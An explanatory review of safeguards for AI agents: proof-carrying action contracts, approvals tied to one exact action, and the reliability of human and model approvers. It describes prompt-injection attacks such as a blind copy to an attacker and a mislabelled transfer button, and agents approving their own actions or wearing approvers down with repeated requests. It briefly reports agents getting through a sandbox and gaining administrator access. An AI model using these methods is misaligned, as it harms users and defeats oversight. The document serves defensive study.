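Ciliberto and colleagues argue that their method requires less work from the people who write the limits. To show that an ordinary policy is safe, its author has to consider every call it permits in every situation. Their example is an autonomous car: a crash is easy to define, but it is much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering could lead to one. In their system, the parties define what must not happen, and the agent justifies one action at a time.

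They also show that a simple policy can be too strict. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within 2,000 euros, but it rejects a trip with nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which total only 1,900. They prove that no safe rule based on the same models and the same view can permit a call that their obligation would forbid. Any rule with a safety proof can also run inside their system, because that proof supplies a proof for each call the rule allows.

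The nightly limit is a weak baseline, though. The refund rule compared each request with the remaining balance, and a travel rule that did the same would accept 900, 500 and 500 without any proof from the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary rule engine can enforce the exact limit if someone has derived it and software can decide whether a request meets it. For a simple budget, the contract therefore mostly saves the work of deriving the rule, and someone still has to write accurate models of the tools. Proofs from the agent are more valuable when a clause is too complex for software to decide in general but the agent can prove that it holds in the case at hand.

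When software can determine whether an action follows a rule, a company can prove its rule checker correct once and never ask the agent for a proof. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for 43 tools used by retail, airline and telecom agents. They proved in Lean that their software permits a tool call only when it satisfies the rules, so the agent can make ordinary tool calls.

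The tests used five small and medium-sized Qwen models. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed data, compared with none when the guard was in place. The task success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained each refusal. The drop to 70.9% was not statistically significant.

On a separate set of attacks, the success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test were only allowed to read data, and their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection may have come from blocking almost every change to data, which can be done without a proof.

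The experiment also suggests that simple proofs take little time to find. When the guard had refused a call because of its arguments, Lean searched for a similar call that the rules would allow, such as spending 40 instead of 70 when only 40 remained. It found one, with a proof, for 88 of 252 refusals, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals, and the live system doesn't use it yet.

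### Valid proofs and bad outcomes

A proof about the gateway's records is only as useful as the match between those records and the world. In the travel contract, the gateway records the cap on each booking before it asks the payment provider to authorise the payment. Let *a* be the amount charged, *u* the provider's limit and *r* the recorded amount. For every booking, the contract relies on

$$a \le u \le r$$

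If this holds, keeping the recorded total below 2,000 euros also keeps the charges below 2,000. The gateway can ensure that *u* ≤ *r*, because it records each amount first and holds the payment credentials. But only the provider can ensure that *a* ≤ *u*. If the provider lets hotels charge 10% above the limit, bookings recorded at 2,000 euros could cost 2,200 even though every proof passed its check.

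Ciliberto and colleagues would fix this by including the tolerance in the recorded amount. The 900-euro booking would then count as 990 euros, which leaves 1,010 and lowers the next cap to 918 euros, rounded down. This fix requires somebody to know about the tolerance beforehand, because no proof checker would reveal it.

Booking confirmations have a similar problem. A digital signature can show that the booking service sent a confirmation, but not that the hotel still holds the room. If old confirmations satisfy the goal, the agency can collect its 300 euros after a hotel has cancelled. The contract can require confirmations that haven't expired, but it then relies on the hotel to keep the room until the stated date.

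Isolating the agent so that it can spend money only through the gateway matters just as much. Suppose the agent finds the family's card number in an old email and spends 1,500 euros directly on a hotel's website, while the gateway has still recorded only 900. The gateway would accept a proof for another 1,100-euro booking, because the proof is about the recorded total.

If the tool models included the agent's outside spending, they would have to allow for spending beyond the budget during any call, so the agent could never prove a call safe and the system would refuse every call. Ciliberto and colleagues instead put the agent in a sandbox with no access to the gateway's files or credentials. Its only network route, if the contract allows one, is to the company that runs the agent's model. That route carries information out without a proof, because the company receives whatever the agent reads.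 In July, OpenAI's agents got through a sandbox that had one permitted connection, so isolation may be the hardest of the seven assumptions to maintain.

The clauses can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. Their own travel contract has a similar gap, at least in its printed formulas. The goal requires a hotel on each of three nights and a granted visa, but doesn't specify a destination. Hotel bookings in three different countries would satisfy it, and the agency would be paid. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, using AI models to draft clauses and search for absurd outcomes that the clauses allow. This might well have caught the gap in their own contract.

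*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much written conditions can miss. In Koomullil's system, the agent proposes an action in a fixed format, with conditions that must hold before and after it. Lean checks these conditions, and a small program then allows or blocks the action. The action certificates can be chained to cover a sequence of steps, though Ciliberto and colleagues' obligation also covers what happens during an action.

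In a test on a sandboxed file system, Koomullil's checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, short of the 95% target he had set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. His checks blocked none of the legitimate destructive actions. He attributes the misses to clauses absent from his conditions and says the log can be used to identify which ones to add. But this helps only after someone has recognised the action as unsafe.

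The appointed expert is another weak point, because the contract treats its verdict as true. If the model rates a terrible hotel 8, the agent can prove that the booking satisfies the rating clause. A hotel could write its description to win a high score, or perhaps hide instructions to the model in a review, which would reintroduce prompt injection. Storing the verdict prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better score, but it also preserves any mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and adversarial cases, and stating in the contract when new evidence can reopen a verdict.

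They don't expect the parties to prove every assumption. Before signing, the parties would list the unproven ones, with the evidence for each, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. The payment provider might promise to respect its limits, and the contract could include a refund if the provider's statements show an overcharge. But a refund would only compensate the family after a loss that the theorem was supposed to prevent.

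### What has been mechanised and tried

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, with explicit assumptions, so a program has checked the mathematics. This is stronger support than He and Yu's proof sketch. Machine checking makes errors in the reasoning from the assumptions to the guarantees less likely, but it can't show that a particular payment provider or sandbox meets those assumptions.

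They report no trial of the system on real or simulated tasks. The travel session is an illustration, and its proof scripts are only schematic. They say that an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much overhead the whole system adds compared with other safeguards. It should also report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals.

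The method's practicality could depend on how long it takes to find proofs. No general procedure can settle every statement a contract might produce, and even when a proof exists, an agent may not find it before its request expires. Reusable components could help by supplying proved facts about common tools, such as the most that a payment can cost. The 2 milliseconds reported by Sankar and colleagues is encouraging for simple limits, but an ordinary rule engine can usually enforce those without a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues do not report how often an agent can find a proof in time for the harder clauses that would justify the extra work.

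## Tying an approval to one exact action

The shop's gateway allows a refund above $50 only after a staff member approves it, but the rule doesn't define what counts as an approval. If the gateway accepts a "yes" typed into a chat the agent can also write in, the agent can approve its own refund. If it accepts approval for "this customer's refund" without checking the amount, the agent can describe a $60 refund to the staff member and then request $600 from the gateway.

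*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a test that both versions fail. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action the system then carries out.

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that 15 pause for approval while the agent is running, most often before a single command or tool call. But a pause isn't always much of a safeguard. In one case that Kodathala and colleagues take from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the outsider who had requested the reset.

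### The payment rule behind the test

The requirement that the agent can't produce the approval comes from multi-factor authentication. A bank that asks for a password and a code from the customer's phone assumes that a thief won't have both. If the customer types both into the same fake website, the thief has both, and the code adds no protection. Similarly, an agent that can read the code or click the "approve" button can approve its own actions, so requiring approval adds no protection.

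The requirement of exactness comes from payment law, where the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it dynamic linking. When a customer makes an online payment that needs strong authentication, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee and generate a code specific to both. Changing either voids the code, and the bank may accept each code only once.

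If a customer approves a payment of 45 euros to a plumber, and malware then changes the amount to 450 euros or substitutes another account, the bank must reject the code. An ordinary one-time code would have worked for any of these payments, because it doesn't depend on the payment. The regulation also requires banks to protect the information on the payer's screen, since otherwise the customer could be shown one payment while approving another.

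Even a payment can be hard to define exactly. The code for a batch must be specific to the total and to the payees, but a batch might contain thousands of account numbers, as someone noted in a question to the EBA, the EU's banking authority. A code can cover all of them, though few payers would read them. An agent's actions are even harder to define. An email has direct and copied recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and changing any of these can turn a harmless message into a leak.

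### From a request to a signature

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), that applies the payment rule to any tool call. Its gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a weekly report to their boss. An attacker has taken control of the agent, so it requests the email with a blind copy to the attacker.

The gateway first translates the request into a canonical description of its effect, with only one way to write each action. The description includes the tool, every argument with its type, all recipients, the user, the session and an expiry time. The gateway converts email addresses to lower case and file paths to their full form, so a different spelling doesn't make the same action look like a new one. It refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. The agent can attach an explanation, but the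 gateway keeps it out of the description.

Next, the gateway computes a digest, or hash, of the description. It also writes an approval card from the description and serves it directly to the user's phone. The agent receives only an approval number. If Δ is the description and *H* the hash function, the phone signs a value *c* that depends on the digest *h*:

$$h = H(\Delta), \qquad c = H(h, id, n, g)$$

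*id* is the approval number, and *n* is a random value that the gateway uses only once. If the user also chooses to allow similar actions, *g* is the digest of that standing permission; otherwise, *g* is empty. The phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that the agent can't reach. Changing one recipient would change *h* and therefore *c*, so the signature would no longer match.

The gateway checks the signature and stores it as a receipt. When the agent returns with the approval number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the request it stored at the start. It doesn't execute anything the agent sends at this stage. If the agent resubmits the request with different arguments, the digests differ and the gateway refuses it.

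Single-use approvals need care when a reply gets lost, as in the earlier double refund. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a request system that accepts each confirmation once. If the agent repeats an identical request after a timeout, the system returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new.

The option to allow similar actions loosens the link between an approval and one exact action, so ASU restricts that option. The gateway drafts the standing permission from the action the user has just approved. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed, and only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length limit, may vary. The permission covers one tool in one session and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

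Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented the parts of their design, and they name *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) as the closest earlier one. In SUDP, too, the user signs the hash of one operation, and a custodian outside the agent performs it. The approval also carries the key that unlocks the stored password, so somebody who copied the custodian's disk couldn't use the password without the user. ASU's gateway holds its own working credentials, which makes it a more attractive target. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another gate, which puts each action into canonical form, checks that somebody has authorised its exact effects, and uses up the authorisation when the action runs.

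### Why the agent can't write the card

In many systems, the approver reads the agent's description of what it wants to do. For the report email, that description would be "Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject 'Weekly report'". This is true but leaves out the blind copy. Binding alone doesn't help, because the user would sign a digest of the full request, including the attacker's address, after reading a description that omits it.

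ASU's card lists both addresses in its title, shows a warning that the email has two recipients, and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's card.

Even when the card is written from the real request, the agent still chooses the values in it. A very long value, or one full of invisible characters, could push the harmful part off the screen, and an argument's name could look like one of the card's headings. ASU therefore makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values with a warning, and keeps names chosen by the agent in their own section. Two different requests must also never produce the same card, because then the user couldn't tell which one they were signing.

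In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar card for web browsers that an AI agent controls. The browser reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit and shows them outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. In one of their tests, a button labelled "Save draft" sent a transfer of 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary confirmation repeats the label, so the user sees a request to save a draft.

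The attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no confirmation, 72% with ordinary confirmation and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no confirmation. However, the approver was a program that refused every action the card marked as high-risk. The experiment therefore showed that the browser correctly marked the attacks in a test set of 13, but it didn't test whether a person would have heeded the warning.

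### Ten agent runtimes

Developers often rely on the approval step built into an agent's runtime, or harness, so Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. In eight of them, they could measure whether an approval was bound to the action. Three of those eight passed, one partially passed and four failed.

| Runtime | Result | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed |
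| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | It runs exactly the code that the approver saw |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The arguments stay on the server during the approval |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejects mismatched confirmations, but anyone who can write to its session store can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | It runs whatever arguments the saved state contains when the run resumes |
| Agno | Fail | It has the same weakness as LangGraph |
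| Pydantic AI | Fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | Fail, low severity | A later piece of code can change arguments that an earlier one approved |

Of the other two, smolagents has no approval step, and the researchers read OpenClaw's code but didn't run it. They didn't test the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

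In five of the eight runtimes, a single-use approval could trigger its action a second time if someone restored an earlier state of the run. The audit also found no runtime that produces a signed record an outsider could check. A company could close several of these gaps by resuming runs only from a service it trusts and giving each approval its own number and expiry.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, has a "pass" in the table, but binding an approval to an action can mean little if the user can't trust what the display shows. The protocol lets a server ask the user a question through a form, and the software passes on whatever text the server wrote. In the researchers' test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests for approval, and both went through when the user accepted. This result is consistent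 with the "pass" because nobody altered an argument after the approval. The specification does tell developers to use a different method for sensitive requests.

Other designs do better. The researchers tried to break the binding in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), where the user signs a mandate for a purchase, and every attempt failed. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest outside design they tested, because its digest covers the whole action. In AP2, the signature covers the merchant's identifier, but the sample card shows a name that the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the same to the user. The specification asks for a trusted display, which the sample card doesn't fully provide.

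### What binding and display each prevent

Kodathala and colleagues ran one gateway in nine modes, each with a different kind of approval, to separate the two effects. They measured success by what reached a set of mock services and ignored the agent's own reports. Four attacks that take place after the user's approval succeeded every time when that approval covered a whole session, and never with ASU. This result nearly follows from the design, but it confirms that the code works as intended.

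The evidence about display is more informative. The researchers took 609 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, and replayed the tool calls through the gateway. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting the attacker's action. The results depended heavily on how the researchers simulated the approver.

| Simulated approver | Agent writes the card | Gateway writes the card and adds the agent's explanation | Gateway's card without the explanation |
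|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. An approver who compares the gateway's card with the task stops nearly every attack that reaches the card. The remaining 0.03 consists of actions that the company's rules allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. But the researchers say the comparison is circular, because this approver checks the card against the gateway's own rendering of the correct action. No person is that reliable, so 0.03 is a best case.

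The gateway's card doesn't help an approver who believes the agent's explanation while that explanation is on the screen, even if it is labeled "untrusted". Removing the explanation lowers attack success to 0.05.

Copying the payment rule literally would also let more attacks through. In a separate comparison, where the agent described its actions honestly and the simulated approver sometimes missed details, 6% of attacks got through with the full card and 20% with a card showing only the payee and the amount. The harmful part of an email may be the body or an extra recipient, and neither appears on such a card.

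### Language models as approvers

Some deployed agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked a little suspicious. Each model saw every request in three versions: the agent's description, the gateway's card with the agent's explanation, and the card alone. Four passes produced 6,120 decisions.

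The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card with the explanation. Every model improved. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best with the description, went from 52% to 100%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the worst, went from 13% to 90%.

The 30% is due more to the descriptions than to the models. Nine of the 23 attacks belonged to families, such as the blind copy, where the agent's description contained no sign of the attack, so even a perfect reader could have recognised at most 14 (61%). By contrast, the models caught 96% of the attacks that used a look-alike web address, because the agent's description repeated the address.

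The hardest attacks to catch on the card replaced the correct value with a plausible one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The card showed the wrong value, but the models had to notice it, and they caught 88% of these attacks.

The better catch rate came with more false alarms. The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the agent's description, but 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid real content, the test used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" for message bodies, which the card displayed and the agent's description didn't. Of the 103 refusals, 88 mentioned the placeholder. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

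The placeholders did little to inflate the catch rate, since only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of attacks mentioned one. If all 81 counted as misses, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks. Even so, a company can expect some false alarms from real content, because a card that shows more details gives the approver more to object to.

The simulated approver believes the agent's explanation, but it had little effect on the models' decisions when they had the card. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. On average, the models refused slightly more harmless requests without it, about 19% compared with 16%. A company that uses human approvers doesn't know whether they will believe the explanation, so leaving it out looks like the safer choice.

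### Three hypotheses behind the proofs

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. The model lets the agent choose every request, see everything the gateway returns and open any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that an action runs under an approval only if the user approved that action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. The first proof needs three hypotheses.

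| Hypothesis | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| H1: The person decides from the gateway's part of the card | The agent writes "send 5 to alice" and the person approves a payment of 500 to an attacker |
| H2: Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own requests |
| H3: The page that displays the card is honest | The page shows one card and asks the phone to sign a different request |

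The researchers removed one hypothesis at a time, and in each case Tamarin found the attack in the right-hand column. This is stronger support than SUDP has, because Yu and colleagues left machine-checking their proofs to future work. The test also shows which hypotheses a company has to satisfy. ASU meets H2 by requiring a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, for the first passkey.

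H3 is necessary because a phone signs with a passkey without displaying what it signs. The user sees only the web page, which comes from the gateway. A compromised gateway could therefore show a card for a harmless action and collect a signature for a different one. The agent can't do this by itself, but the gateway's web page becomes another trusted component.

The signature remains valid even if H1 or H3 fails. Anyone with the user's public key can confirm that the phone signed the payment of 500 to the attacker, but not that the user knew what the phone was signing. In a dispute, a deceived user's receipt would look the same as a willing user's. Unless all three hypotheses hold, the researchers claim only that the receipt proves what the phone signed.

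Tamarin analyzes the protocol, so it couldn't test H1, which is about whether people read the card. The model also leaves out the free text that a standing permission allows to vary, so the proofs don't cover what an agent writes there.

### The second device, repeated requests and people

ASU's use of a separate phone made no measurable difference in these experiments. The researchers compared ASU with a version that showed the same gateway-written card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The results matched in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The three exceptions came from the option to allow similar actions, which only the phone version offered.

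That result was almost inevitable, because the attacker in the experiments controlled the agent but never the machine's display. The phone protects against a break-in that reaches the whole machine, which the experiments didn't simulate. It also holds the key for the signed receipt. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so a company has some reason to worry about a break-in of that kind. A company that isn't worried about one and doesn't need receipts for outsiders may do just as well with a trusted card on the same screen.

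Binding also can't stop an agent from asking again. When the gateway didn't limit repeated requests, an agent that kept asking eventually got approval in every trial with a simulated approver who sometimes misses details. ASU allows one open card per session and six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. Under these limits, attacks by repetition still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, depending on the policy.

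A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the approver misses the problem on 20% of cards, which is what the researchers assumed for a small change in an email address. The chance of at least one mistake in *k* cards is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^k$$

If each card has a 20% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, with three cards before the lockout. With 30 cards, the number of requests in the test, it is above 99%. Stricter limits lower the chance, but even a single card would leave 20%, and an honest agent that gets a few requests wrong would lock itself out sooner. Approval also can't protect against actions that the rules allow without asking, including a large payment split into small ones.

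All of these approvers were programs or language models. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the error rates in their simulation, and they make no claim about how often people would catch the attacks. In the AgentDojo test, results for the attentive approver and the one that takes the agent's text as true differ by 51 percentage points on the same card, and a company can't learn from the study which of the two its staff resemble.

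Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested volunteers' approval decisions, though not with ASU's card. Volunteers who saw a short description of each action approved 55% of the unsafe requests, and those who saw its exact arguments approved 43%. With 20 people in each group, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Some of the unsafe requests would also have looked harmless on an accurate card. In one, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file. The card would show the correct file name and recipient. If the user signed, the gateway would send the file as approved, and the user would have authorized a disclosure they had told the agent not to make.

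## Choosing approvers and counting their mistakes

A signature that covers one exact action protects a company only as well as the person or program signing it can judge that action. Approvers make two kinds of mistake: misses, which let unsafe actions through, and false refusals, which block safe ones. A company needs to know how often each approver makes each kind of mistake. It also needs to know whether its approvers miss the same unsafe actions, because if they do, a second approval adds little to the first.

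### How people handle approval requests

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no, though some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

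The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful review defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

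About three-quarters of the same people said they still look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access. These are self-reports, and people tend to overrate their own diligence.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about the code their agents write and, separately, about the actions their agents ask to perform. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even careful code review wouldn't reveal a command that copies a password file, because the command leaves no trace in the finished code.

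Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did, so a company can't assume that high stakes will make its staff careful.

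In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and flaws that nobody had yet exploited. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user couldn't tell from the request what the action would do (six reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains.

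People tend to post about disasters rather than sessions where nothing went wrong, so these reports can't show how often review fails. They suggest, though, that the most common failure is that nobody reviews the agent's actions. According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

To measure how often people approve dangerous actions, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

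The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, though they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also comparing people with a product it sells. Even so, the 17% is perhaps the more worrying number, because fatigue can't explain it. Cutting the number of requests would probably have raised the catch rate by only a few points.

### A model as the reviewer

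In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which let the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Almost everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier built on a Claude model.

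The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier missed more actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

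Under this design, if the agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts separately. It now receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public.

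The review has a fast first stage that is instructed to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, of 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |

An action stays blocked only if both stages reject it, so the second stage can remove refusals but never add any, which is why false refusals fell and misses rose. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

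In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Auto mode did much better than people in the experiment with paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), but those commands were meant to look dangerous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test built from 128 scenarios, with prompts that varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions and refused 19.8% of the safe ones. Some of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of those that did. This is a second-hand account of a test on an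 older model, and another Claude model did much of the labelling, with people checking. The result fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier struggles when the user's wishes are unclear.

A third test measured attacks through planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a reviewer, so this result doesn't show much about how well the reviewer works. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more useful. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, so that reviewer seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

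In auto mode, the agent and its reviewer are both Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents them from influencing its decision, but if both models learned the same wrong assumption about a command, the reviewer will still repeat the agent's mistake.

### Mistakes that approvers share

Anthropic's totals for the 1,053 dangerous commands also show how far people and auto mode missed the same ones.

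| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped six more of the 1,053 commands, reducing the number that ran from 116 to 110. If testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, about 100 would have run. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where their decision could have changed the outcome.

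That 5% is the number to look for when adding any approver. An approver's overall catch rate is of little use, because the other approvers may already catch most of the same mistakes.

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a vote among the versions decides the output. The method relies on separate teams making separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but multiple versions failed on the same test much more often than independence predicts. In a conclusion that the engineer Ganssle quotes on his blog, they reject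 the model of independent errors at the 99% confidence level, though only for the program they studied.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, later supported Knight and Leveson's doubts in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

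Language models have more in common than those programmers did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Coming from the same company raised the agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors. When one model graded another, it also tended to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

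Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on what such agreement is worth. Their judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared each choice with a trusted label. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

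Ten judges count as ten if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they count as about 3.5 independent judges.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, did worse by this measure. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges that each err on 8% of cases, that means both err on about 5% of cases instead of 0.64%. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority vote was less accurate than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%.

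The exact correlations may differ when the task is approving a deletion rather than judging which answer is better. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge, so the problem isn't limited to one set-up.

Using a second reviewer from another company therefore helps less than one might expect, and choosing a model of a different size may help more. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's tests, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right less often than a majority vote of the three leading models. A weak but different model is probably better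 used to refer requests to a person than to cast an equal vote.

### What a quorum is worth

Suppose a company uses three reviewers, each of which misses 10% of unsafe actions, and requires all three to approve. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe action gets through with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from one shared blind spot, such as a missing entry in an inventory that all three rely on. That blind spot covers 5% of unsafe actions, and all three miss every one of them. On the other 95%, each reviewer misses about 5.3% independently, so the chance that all three miss is

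$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times the first figure. More reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring it below 5%.

Good actions suffer too. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, independently, requiring unanimity blocks

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.143$$

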